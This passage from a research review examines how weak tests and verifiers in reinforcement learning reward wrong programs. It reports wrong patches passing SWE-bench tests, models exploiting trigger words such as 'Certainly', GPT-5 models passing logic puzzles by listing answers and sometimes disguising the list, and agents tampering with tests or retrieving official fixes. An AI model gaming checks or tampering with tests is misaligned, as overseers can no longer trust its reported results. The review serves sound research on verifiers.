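    return [escape(item) for item in value]
```

The function correctly returns `x&amp;y` for `x&y` and `&lt;p&gt;` for `<p>`. But it calls Django's `escape`, which escapes every string, even one marked as safe. If a programmer marks `<p>` as safe to start a paragraph, the reader will see the characters `<p>` on the page. A correct version would call `conditional_escape`, which leaves safe strings unchanged.

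The official tests include safe strings, so they would reject this patch. The test that Yang and colleagues' model wrote included none and checked only one of the two places it should have, so it could accept the faulty filter.

That test still earned a full reward because it failed before the official fix and passed afterwards. Any test that uses `escapeseq` would fail before the fix, since the filter doesn't exist yet. Weak tests matter because the finished system writes 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue, then submits the patch that does best on those tests.

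A stricter check would try each test suite on several correct and several incorrect patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for 619 tasks.

### What more tests revealed about MBPP

EvalPlus (2023) was an early attempt to fix weak tests. It added automatically generated tests to HumanEval and MBPP. The expanded MBPP, called MBPP+, has about 105 tests per task, up from 3 in MBPP.

A program that passes the original tests but fails the new ones is not necessarily a false positive. Zhang collected 2,821 such cases from one model's training and reviewed them all under written rules. Only about 48% were clearly wrong programs. In other cases, the new tests were at fault.

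### How many tasks accept a wrong patch?

Rajan looked for wrong patches that would pass the official tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A language model tried to write such patches, and Rajan ran the tests on them. If a patch failed, the model could study the failures and try again. A task counted as *hackable* if at least one wrong patch passed.

The first version of the study reported that 14 of the 49 tasks (about 28.5%) were hackable, along with 4 of 16 tasks (25%) in R2E-Gym, a training set. Rajan later reduced the 14 to 11 (22.4%) because the supposedly wrong patch in the other three tasks was the official fix, so the model had solved the task when asked to get it wrong. The R2E-Gym figure is less certain because Rajan didn't keep the patches, and the true count may be as low as two.

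The rate also depends on who attacks the tests and what counts as wrong. The table gives Rajan's results for the same 49 tasks.

| Attacker | What counts as a wrong patch | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Behaves differently from the official fix | 22.4% |
| Original | A person also judged it to be a hack | 16.3% |
| Original | Differs on an input that the issue describes | 8.2% |
| Stronger, official fix hidden | Behaves differently from the official fix | 32.0% |
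| Stronger, shown part of the official fix | Behaves differently from the official fix | 57.8% |

The broadest definition may count some correct patches as wrong, because a valid fix can behave differently from the official one. But a better attacker might find wrong patches that these attackers missed. The sample also covers only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

Rajan first found that 134 AI systems scored about 14 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks than on others of similar difficulty, which suggested that weak tests were inflating their scores. This evidence weakened when Rajan later labelled tasks as hackable at random and found a gap that large 8% of the time. Repeated attacks with a stronger model gave better evidence that weak tests raise scores, but Rajan describes the effect as modest.

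### How many accepted patches are wrong?

A task's tests may accept a wrong patch that no model would submit, so other audits examine patches that models wrote while trying to solve the task.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues examined 1,854 passing patches that a small open model wrote for tasks from SWE-Gym, another training set. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed that it broke something. The script had to give the same output for the original code and the official fix, but a different output for the patch.

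By this standard, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. Another 37.3% were undecided, and the script could not detect patches that fixed only part of the problem, so the true share could be higher. But some of the patches counted as wrong may have been correct. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of them without knowing the verdicts, and one found 10 wrong while the other found 12 wrong.

Rajan found far fewer wrong patches on the leaderboard of DeepSWE 1.1, a newer benchmark. Of 1,344 passing patches from five high-scoring models, 542 behaved differently from the official fix on a requirement stated in the task. Two language models both judged 47 of these wrong, and a stricter review by a language model confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of all passing patches.

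Rajan also cites TestJack, which rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models and attempts as well as different rules, so the standard of proof may explain only part of the gap. Rajan describes the 0.9% figure as a lower bound.

### Where SWE-bench Verified stands

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from the original SWE-bench. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), 93 annotators reviewed 1,699 tasks, flagged 61.1% for unfair tests, and kept 500. The annotators looked only for tests that reject valid patches, not for tests that accept wrong ones.

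Later studies found many wrong patches that pass the tests. *RoboBugBench* cites one study that found such a patch for 77% of the tasks, and another that found 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently from the official fix. *SWE-ABS* ran stronger tests on 11,041 accepted patches from 30 leading agents and rejected 2,184 (about 20%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

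OpenAI retired the benchmark in February 2026 after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) explains that OpenAI had chosen tasks on which models performed inconsistently, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, would have flawed tests. Researchers still use the benchmark. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, for example, used it to compare training sets.

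A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, has had similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The benchmark's developers then released a repaired version, but Rajan found wrong patches that passed in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In another 35, Rajan could not tell whether the passing patches were correct.

### Writing tests against faulty programs

A test is useful if it rejects programs that are nearly correct. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, generate tests by starting from such programs:

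1. A language model writes many faulty solutions to a problem. The researchers keep those that pass some of the existing tests but not all, and remove any that fail in the same pattern as another.
2. The model sees groups of these programs and writes tests that should make at least one of them fail.
3. A separate program discards inputs that break the problem's rules. The researchers run a reference solution to get the correct outputs, then keep only tests that at least one faulty program fails.
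4. They group the tests by which faulty programs they catch and choose some from each group, so the final suite covers a variety of errors.

Removing programs that pass every existing test can discard faulty programs that the new tests should catch. If the existing suite were the three tests for `largest`, the process would discard `largest` as apparently correct, despite its bug. Tests aimed at other faulty programs might still expose the bug.

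Zhang, Xu and colleagues started instead from wrong patches that had passed the tests. They turned the scripts that exposed these patches into 493 new tests, but these caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from later training runs. The new tests covered 143 of the 512 training tasks and targeted only patches that broke working code.

### Tests that reject correct programs

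Generated tests need checking too. When Rajan had a language model write tests to reject patches known to be wrong, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the official fix. One was written as if Django's `escape` turned `&lt;` back into `<`, which is the opposite of what it does.

A useful test must pass on the official fix and fail on the wrong patch, because a test that accepts everything would also pass on the fix. In one experiment, a language-model judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by new tests, but Rajan ran the tests and could confirm only one repair.

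A test can also be so closely tied to the official fix that it rejects other valid solutions. *SWE-ABS* found such tests in 53 of 500 tasks and revised or removed them before publishing its main results, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes verifiers written by a language model that rejected permitted ways of representing an answer. In some cases, the model had tested its verifier only on solutions that the faulty check accepted, so the tests could not reveal the fault.

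Human-written tests also have this fault. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks they assessed had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. For example, one issue asked developers to add a warning to pandas without giving the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the official fix. The researchers repaired some of these tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, without changing the tests. In one case, adding one sentence raised a model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

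### What stricter tests cost

Checking new tests against many correct programs reduces the risk of tying them to one solution. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, 2026) did this with programming contest problems, which come with many human submissions already labelled correct or incorrect. They had a language model write code to generate test inputs, then ran correct submissions on those inputs to get the expected outputs. They kept a set of tests only if at least two submissions agreed on every output.

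On 257 problems, the new tests reduced the average share of incorrect submissions that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. They also reduced the share of correct submissions that passed from 99.99% to 89.98%. At these rates, if a model gets 20% of its programs right, the share of accepted programs that are wrong would fall from about 25% to 9%.

Not all of those rejections are false negatives. A submission labelled correct may contain a bug that the old tests missed, the new test may be invalid, or the problem may have several correct answers but the test allows only one. Chambon and colleagues examined eight problems individually to see which explanation applied. The table shows submission pass rates before and after they added the tests.

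| Problem | Incorrect submissions that pass | Correct submissions that pass | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.9% → 0% | 100% → 98.3% | The tests caught 26 incorrect submissions, plus three buggy ones labelled correct |
| 64 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | The original tests were already good enough |
| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.7% | The tests found real bugs in submissions labelled correct |
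| 77 | 20.3% → 3.0% | 100% → 80.5% | A hard problem with details that the old tests missed |
| 97 | 27.6% → 0% | 100% → 48.0% | An input broke the problem's rules |
| 86 | 6.7% → 0.1% | 100% → 48.2% | Some inputs were invalid or ambiguous |
| 67 | 5.3% → 0% | 100% → 11.8% | Large inputs made correct programs run out of time |
| 88 | 2.0% → 0% | 100% → 18.2% | The tests rejected too many correct programs even after filtering |

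For problem 67, the tests eliminated the remaining false positives but rejected 15 of the 17 correct submissions. Someone who measured only false positives would have considered the tests a complete success.

These results come from the tests before filtering. Chambon and colleagues then remove a test if more than 20% of correct submissions time out on it, or more than 40% crash or give the wrong output. They limit how many tests they remove from each problem. They drop a problem if its remaining tests still reject more than a quarter of the correct submissions or accept more than 5% of the incorrect ones. Under these rules, they keep problem 77 and drop problem 88.

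They avoid stricter filtering partly because it could leave mostly easy problems. It could also remove good tests. For example, requiring every submission labelled correct to pass would have deleted the valid tests for problem 20 that found bugs in those submissions.

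## What does a model learn when wrong programs are rewarded?

Training a model on the results of a weak test suite rewards some wrong programs. In experiments, the effect ranges from almost no damage to a model that can no longer do the task. The damage depends more on whether a single habit gets wrong answers accepted across many tasks than on how many wrong answers the verifier accepts.

### From pass or fail to an update

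Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. As described earlier, the algorithm compares each answer's reward *r* with the average for its group. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

*A* = (*r* − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes the answer more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

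Suppose a model writes eight versions of `largest`. Two are correct, two start the maximum at 0, and four crash. A perfect verifier accepts only the two correct programs, so each of those gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The three tests from the first section also accept the two programs that start at 0, so all four accepted programs get an advantage of 1. The update then reinforces the bug as much as the correct solution, and reinforces the correct solution less than it would with a perfect verifier.

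In another group, one program has the bug and the other seven crash. The buggy program gets an advantage of 2.65, the only positive advantage in the group. If all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

Random verifier errors tend to average out over many such groups, while persistent errors remain. If a verifier accepts a wrong program at random one time in ten, that program's average reward is 0.1, compared with 1 for a correct program. If the verifier accepts the wrong program every time, its average reward is also 1, so repeated checks can't distinguish it from the correct one.

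### Random errors mostly slow learning

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors while training Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on MBPP. With probability *p*, they reversed every test result in a group, and they drew again each time the problem came up. Reversing all the results turns each advantage *A* into −*A*, so the average advantage is:

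(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*

When *p* is 0.2, the average update is still in the right direction but only 60% as strong as normal. When *p* is 0.5, the test results carry no information.

The results fit this calculation. Without added noise, the model scored 0.890 on validation problems. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point on average, 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and 40% lowered it much more. The estimates are imprecise, and the true loss at 20% noise could be as large as 2.9 points. Zhang cites this study as showing that training tolerates 15% noise, but the study's revised version says the results don't establish a general threshold.

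Reversing the results of individual programs seemed to do more harm than reversing whole groups. At 10% noise, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though this is based on only two runs. The reason is probably that reversing individual results can rank a wrong program above a correct one in the same group.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges, whose errors are not random. The trained model's score peaked at 0.871 with a large judge. With a small judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising.

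The "noise-free" runs used MBPP's three original tests per problem for both training and evaluation, so any wrong program that passed those tests counted as correct in both. The study measures the effect of adding random errors to a weak test suite, not the effect of the suite's own errors.

### Two runs that differ only in their tests

Zhang measured the effect of the suite's own errors by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, in two ways on the same 250 MBPP tasks. The *leaky arm* earned rewards by passing the original tests, and the *hardened arm* by passing the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+. The arms were otherwise identical, each with five runs of 400 steps using different random seeds. Zhang then tested both arms on 292 new tasks, using the extra tests to judge the programs.

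The hardened arm finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Before the experiment, Zhang set 1.5 points as the largest gap that would count as harmless. Both arms improved by two to three points on new MBPP tasks, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small gap.

During training, though, the leaky arm's reward was 8.37 points higher than the hardened arm's. A developer who compared only rewards would have thought the leaky arm was learning to program much better.

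Real bugs account for only part of this inflation. Zhang's count of false positives includes every rewarded program that failed the extra tests, but only about 48% of those programs were clearly wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because a few tasks supplied many of the cases. Zhang's first estimate was 69%, and it fell as further review found more faults in the extra tests.

One faulty set of tests checked a function that finds the length of the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution replaced its running maximum with the latest count, even when that count was smaller, so the tests required 0 for "Aaa" although the correct answer is 1. A correct program could earn a reward in the leaky arm but not in the hardened arm.

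### Finding the leaks before training

Zhang also tested whether a low-compute audit before training could predict which tasks would give false rewards. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran the original and extra tests on them. A task's *leakiness* is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4.

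Leakiness predicted the share of each task's rewards that went to false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed the correlation. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of the false positives.

The audit can miss leaks, especially on hard tasks where few of the 16 programs pass the original tests. Training later exposed false positives on 74 tasks that had appeared clean. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes a related check, fuzzing, which looks for a verifier's errors before training by running it on many automatically generated outputs.

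A model does not necessarily learn less on a leaky task. On new tasks that the audit flagged, the hardened arm finished 1.6 points ahead, but most of that lead came from five tasks. In a second model family, the leaky arm was ahead by 1.4 points on such tasks.

### Did training teach the errors or select them?

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. Several findings support this:

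- About 15% of the leaky arm's rewarded programs were false positives near the start of training, and this share hardly changed.
- Zhang examined 11 tasks with persistent false positives. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the false positives of untrained models as among those of trained ones.
- On the task with the most false positives, all 55 clearly wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick.
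- Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth in false positives, although for one model the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

The advantage formula helps explain the lack of growth. When a correct and a wrong program both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. But in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, depending on the model, every passing program was a false positive. These groups put some pressure on the model towards wrong programs, but the experiment detected no effect from it.

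A standing reward for a wrong program may not have had much time to affect the model. Zhang's totals imply that each 400-step run produced about 6,400 programs, or 800 groups of eight. With 250 tasks, each task came up only about three times, so the model had few chances to earn that reward on any one task.

The experiment was also limited to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions, and five runs per arm can't reliably detect a gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The result puts a bound on the harm these tests did in this setting, but longer training, larger models or harder tasks could give different results.

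### One word that earns a full reward

Systematic errors can do far more harm when the model can trigger them on every problem. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved in one attempt after training.

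| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
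| *Before training* | 20.6 | 16.2 |

The model learned to begin its answers with "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic as usual. Soon nearly every answer earned a reward, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped. The model ended up better than before training but well below its potential.

With "python", the model learned to write text that looked like Python code and then invent its output. The reward reinforced this way of answering, which produced wrong results, and the model lost the ability it had started with.

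Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with *conditional advantage*. They take all the answers that contain a trigger, calculate their advantages with the perfect checker, and average them. A positive figure means that answers with the trigger tend to be more accurate than the rest. They then trained separate models with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

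| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The two triggers linked to correct answers limited learning but did not prevent it. "Let me verify" was linked to wrong answers but fairly rare, and the model learned to solve the problems without it. "Reason step by" was more common, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

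A verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how well training will go. In one test, a verifier accepted near misses in only one direction, either too high or too low. It initially accepted fewer wrong answers than a verifier that allowed near misses in both directions, but training went worse, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

When a trigger word earned a false reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally, because a correct answer earned the reward every time.

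Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because a model can often learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Occasionally using the perfect checker also helped. Using it at one step in ten largely repaired the damage from "Certainly", but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

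### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors deliberately. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar problem in a checker for logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and lists which go east and which go west. The task is to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer gives every listed train the right direction.

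A model can pass by writing "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" and so on. This list is sufficient for the trains in the puzzle, but it isn't a rule and can't classify a new train.

Helff and colleagues catch such answers by renaming the trains and cars and running the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works because the colours haven't changed, but the list fails because it uses the old names.

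Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to models including OpenAI's GPT-5 family. On the 250 hardest, GPT-5 nano used a shortcut to pass 184 times, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting 59 times, and GPT-5 once. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, so allowing it more reasoning made shortcuts more common. Models not trained with RLVR used no shortcuts, but the researchers had to infer how OpenAI trained its models.

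Some answers disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 1_1". Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the shortcut. This is speculative, since the ordinary checker rewards an undisguised list just as much.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the checker causes the shortcut. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming test. For the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the ordinary reward and the reward under the renaming test rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. For the copy trained with the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero.

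### Why one leak did little and another ruined the model

These experiments differ in how many problems a shortcut works on. "Certainly" earns a reward on every sum, and a list of trains passes every puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to use the same shortcut on the next problem. Starting a running maximum at 0 earns a false reward on one programming task but rarely helps on others. Most of Zhang's tasks had few false positives, so learning to write correct programs was still the best general way to earn rewards.

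Gupta and Joshi cite another study that fits this explanation, in which researchers replaced some or all of the reference answers to mathematics questions with the model's own wrong answers. These errors were persistent, but each applied to only one question. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

Gupta and Joshi classify Zhang's leaks as errors that the model cannot exploit. That seems too strong, because untrained models already wrote many of the wrong programs that earned rewards. However, the models lacked a shortcut that worked across tasks.

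The results with trigger phrases suggest that a common wrong answer should become more common if it keeps earning rewards, but Zhang saw no increase even on the leaky tasks. This may be because the model saw each task only about three times, though nobody has repeated the experiment with many more repetitions of each task.

Agents that repair real software can use more general shortcuts, such as looking up the official fix. *The Verification Horizon* reports that a Qwen model passed the tests in 60% of its training attempts overall, 72% of those where it retrieved an existing solution, and 47% of those where it tampered with the tests. Ordinary training would therefore tend to reinforce retrieval more than tampering.

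The Qwen Team responded by filtering out tasks with unclear instructions or badly matched tests and by monitoring how the agent reached its solution. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the agent solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team changed several things at once, so we can't tell from these figures how much harm the weak tests had done. Still, the results show that false rewards can be a serious problem for more capable agents than the ones Zhang trained.

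### Learning only from failures

Xu and colleagues use *negative-only policy optimization* to avoid rewarding false positives. The method makes rejected answers less likely and doesn't directly reinforce accepted ones.

Two rules control how hard it pushes. The first compares the probability that the current model gives a rejected answer, π, with the probability that the original model gave it, π₀. The loss for that answer is:

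(2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

The setting β controls how quickly the push fades as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, the push falls to a fifth of its starting strength when the answer is one-ninth as likely as it was at the start. This stops the model from changing endlessly to avoid answers it already rarely gives.

The second rule multiplies the push by the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the method applies a quarter of the push to each of the 12 failures. If none pass, it makes no update, because making the failed answers less likely would make others more likely, and there is no sign that those are any better.

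If a group contains correct programs, buggy programs that start the maximum at 0, and programs that crash, the method suppresses only the ones that crash. The buggy programs get no direct reward, but they can still become more common as crashes become rarer. The same is true of the correct programs, because the tests give both kinds the same result.

Xu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on five benchmarks for code, logic and mathematics, using partial verifiers for training and full ones for evaluation. With 16 attempts per problem, a 4-billion-parameter model solved an average of 52.9% of problems at least once, compared with 48.9% with GRPO and 46.9% before training. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

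The advantage depends on the number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems for which the smaller model wrote at least one correct program.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| 16 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| 128 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 61.0 |
| 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO, which rewarded programs for passing the training tests, made the model much better at writing a correct program in one attempt, even though about a fifth of the passing programs were wrong before training began. The trained model did worse than the untrained model when both had many attempts, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions the model tried.

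Negative-only training kept that range wider, but a user with 512 programs still has to find a correct one. The public tests can't do this reliably because they also accept wrong programs. The method is therefore most useful to someone who can run a better check when choosing a program than during training.

These results also don't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding false positives. Xu and colleagues changed the training algorithm and kept the tests the same, the reverse of Zhang's design. They cite earlier work in which penalising wrong answers preserved variety, so some of the gain might remain even with a perfect verifier.

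The method also needs a verifier whose rejections are reliable and reasonably common. On the mathematics benchmark, the verifier was a language model that rejected only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, and GRPO did slightly better than the method with the larger model. Tests that reject valid fixes are common in software repair and would be a worse problem, because the method would train the model to avoid correct solutions.

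## What do step-by-step graders of reasoning miss?

Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem can miss flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right result. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read language models' solutions that ended in the correct answer. They found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of the solutions to the hardest set of competition problems.

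Process reward models can catch such errors, but they score only the steps that a model wrote. A solution can get high scores throughout and still leave out a case or a check that its conclusion needs.

### Where the step labels come from

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built an influential early grader, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. A step was positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor suggestion. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict these labels.

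They used the grader to choose the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer on 78.2% of problems. A grader trained only on final answers did worse, and the gap grew with the number of solutions. Since the researchers judged each chosen solution by its final answer, the result doesn't show whether the reasoning was complete.

Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by sampling continuations. They cut a solution off after step *i*, have a model finish it *N* times, and calculate:

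*mc*ᵢ = continuations that reach the correct answer / *N*

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) treats a step as potentially correct if at least one continuation from it reaches the correct answer. To find the first error in a wrong solution, it tests the middle step, then searches the second half if any continuation from that step succeeds and the first half if none does.

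This measures whether the solution can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that the label depends on what comes after the step and on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model may recover from a mistake, and a weak one may fail after a correct step.

### From step scores to one score

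Graders usually look for the first error, because it is unclear whether the steps after it should count as correct. If a solution calculates *x* = 2 when *x* is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but uses the wrong number. Lightman and colleagues therefore collected labels only up to the first wrong step. ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions, requires a grader to identify the earliest wrong step or declare every step correct.

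To choose between whole solutions, developers combine the step scores into one number. The table shows three ways of doing this with invented scores.

| Solution | Minimum | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps scoring 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 4.75 |
| The same solution with one step deleted | 0.95 | 0.81 | 3.80 |
| Four steps scoring 0.99 and one scoring 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4.26 |

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. Jia and colleagues argue that a chain is only as strong as its weakest step, and that sums and averages don't account for which step caused the failure. In the table, the sum ranks a solution with a probable error above one with a deleted step. Padding also raises the sum, since every extra step adds to it.

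The minimum and the product of the step scores have the opposite weakness, since deleting a step can't lower either one if the other scores stay the same. So a missing step lowers the result only if the grader marks down a later step that relied on it.

In principle, a step grader could catch an omission. Jia and colleagues count a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Under that definition, "so this is the smallest" is a wrong step if the solution skipped a smaller candidate. But a grader may check only what the step says about its own candidate. And if a solution stops before it states a conclusion, there may be no wrong step to find.

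### The prime that the solution never reversed

She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, give an example from ProcessBench. The problem defines an emirp as an integer whose digits form a prime when reversed, and asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp. The way to solve it is to reverse the two-digit primes in order:

- 11 gives 11, which is prime.
- 13 gives 31, which is prime.
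- 17 gives 71, which is prime.
- 19 gives 91, which is 7 × 13, so the answer is 19.

Step 7 of the solution identified 19 as prime but didn't reverse its digits. Step 8 moved on to 23, correctly found that 32 is not prime, and gave 23 as the answer. The statements about 19 and 23 individually were all true.

Two graders that output a score directly gave step 8 scores of 0.99 and 0.86. R-PRM, a grader by She and colleagues, gave it 0.05. Before its verdict, R-PRM writes an analysis that reviews the earlier steps, identifies the current step's purpose, and checks the step's data and calculations. Its analysis of step 8 included the objection that the solution had not properly ruled out smaller primes.

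To train R-PRM, the researchers had a larger model analyse steps that people had labelled, and kept the analyses whose verdicts matched the labels. They trained a smaller model on these, then trained it further to prefer analyses that led to correct verdicts. R-PRM scores a step by averaging the probability of "yes, this step is correct" over ten analyses.

The example shows that a grader can detect this kind of omission, but R-PRM is not better in every respect. The grader that gave 0.99 was trained on much more data and did slightly better on ProcessBench, with an average F1 of 73.5 to R-PRM's 70.4. The grader that gave 0.86 was trained on the same human labels as R-PRM. On the hardest problems, R-PRM found the first error in 55.5% of flawed solutions, compared with 29.8% for that grader. But R-PRM accepted only 65.6% of correct solutions, while that grader accepted 86.1%.

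Labels from sampled continuations would probably expose the skipped 19, because most continuations after step 8 would answer 23. But if the solution had skipped 17 and tested 19 properly, its answer would be right, the continuations would succeed, and every step would get a positive label, even though the solution never ruled out 17.

### Deleted steps and invented facts

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) took worked solutions and either deleted a required calculation or added an invented supporting fact. Four models then judged whether the answer followed. The table shows how often each model marked a solution invalid.

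| Judge | Intact solution | Deleted step | Invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of the invented facts but only 4.7% of the deletions, so it wasn't approving everything. Madiraju had predicted that judges would be more lenient towards invented facts than towards deletions. The proposed explanation is that a judge can see an invented fact in the text but has to reconstruct the derivation to notice that part of it is missing.

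Madiraju cautions that a judge may be right to pass a solution if the reader can infer the missing step. Suppose a solution calculates that 14 toys at $3 each bring in $42, then subtracts $10 in costs to get $32. Without the first calculation, the solution is harder to read, but the answer still follows from the problem. The pass rates therefore show how rarely judges react to missing steps, not how often they accept invalid reasoning. Skipping 19 is different because filling that gap changes the answer.

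The results for the smaller judges are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-3B answered "valid" for 148 of 150 solutions in one condition. The experiment had no control solutions with plain arithmetic errors, so it can't show whether the model misses omissions in particular or approves nearly every solution.

How much a proof may leave out depends partly on the reader. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) notes that an expert may prefer a compressed proof and fill in the omitted steps, while a beginner needs to see them. The paper's completeness check allows some compression. Each step must follow from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. A language model checks this separately from the final answer.

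### Missing conditions and redundant steps

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested graders on nine categories in *PRMBENCH*. For eight of them, GPT-4o introduced one kind of error into correct solutions, such as a contradiction between steps or a rule that doesn't apply. The ninth used several correct solutions to the same problem, to test whether graders accept different approaches. Two of the categories match the errors this report follows: missing conditions are omissions, and redundant steps are unnecessary parts.

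The scores combine performance on correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing gets about 50.

| Grader | Missing conditions | Redundant steps | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.6 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Open process reward models, average | 54.4 | 50.5 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 57.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 60.3 | 68.5 | 68.8 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed since. The results also show a problem with how developers evaluate graders. Many graders were biased towards approval. One accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of incorrect ones.

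That bias barely affected best-of-eight selection. Across seven graders, the benchmark score was almost unrelated to how often a grader picked a solution with the right answer. The grader with the lowest benchmark score, 47.0, picked right answers slightly more often than the one with the highest, 65.5. Success at best-of-N selection is therefore poor evidence that a grader notices faulty or missing steps.

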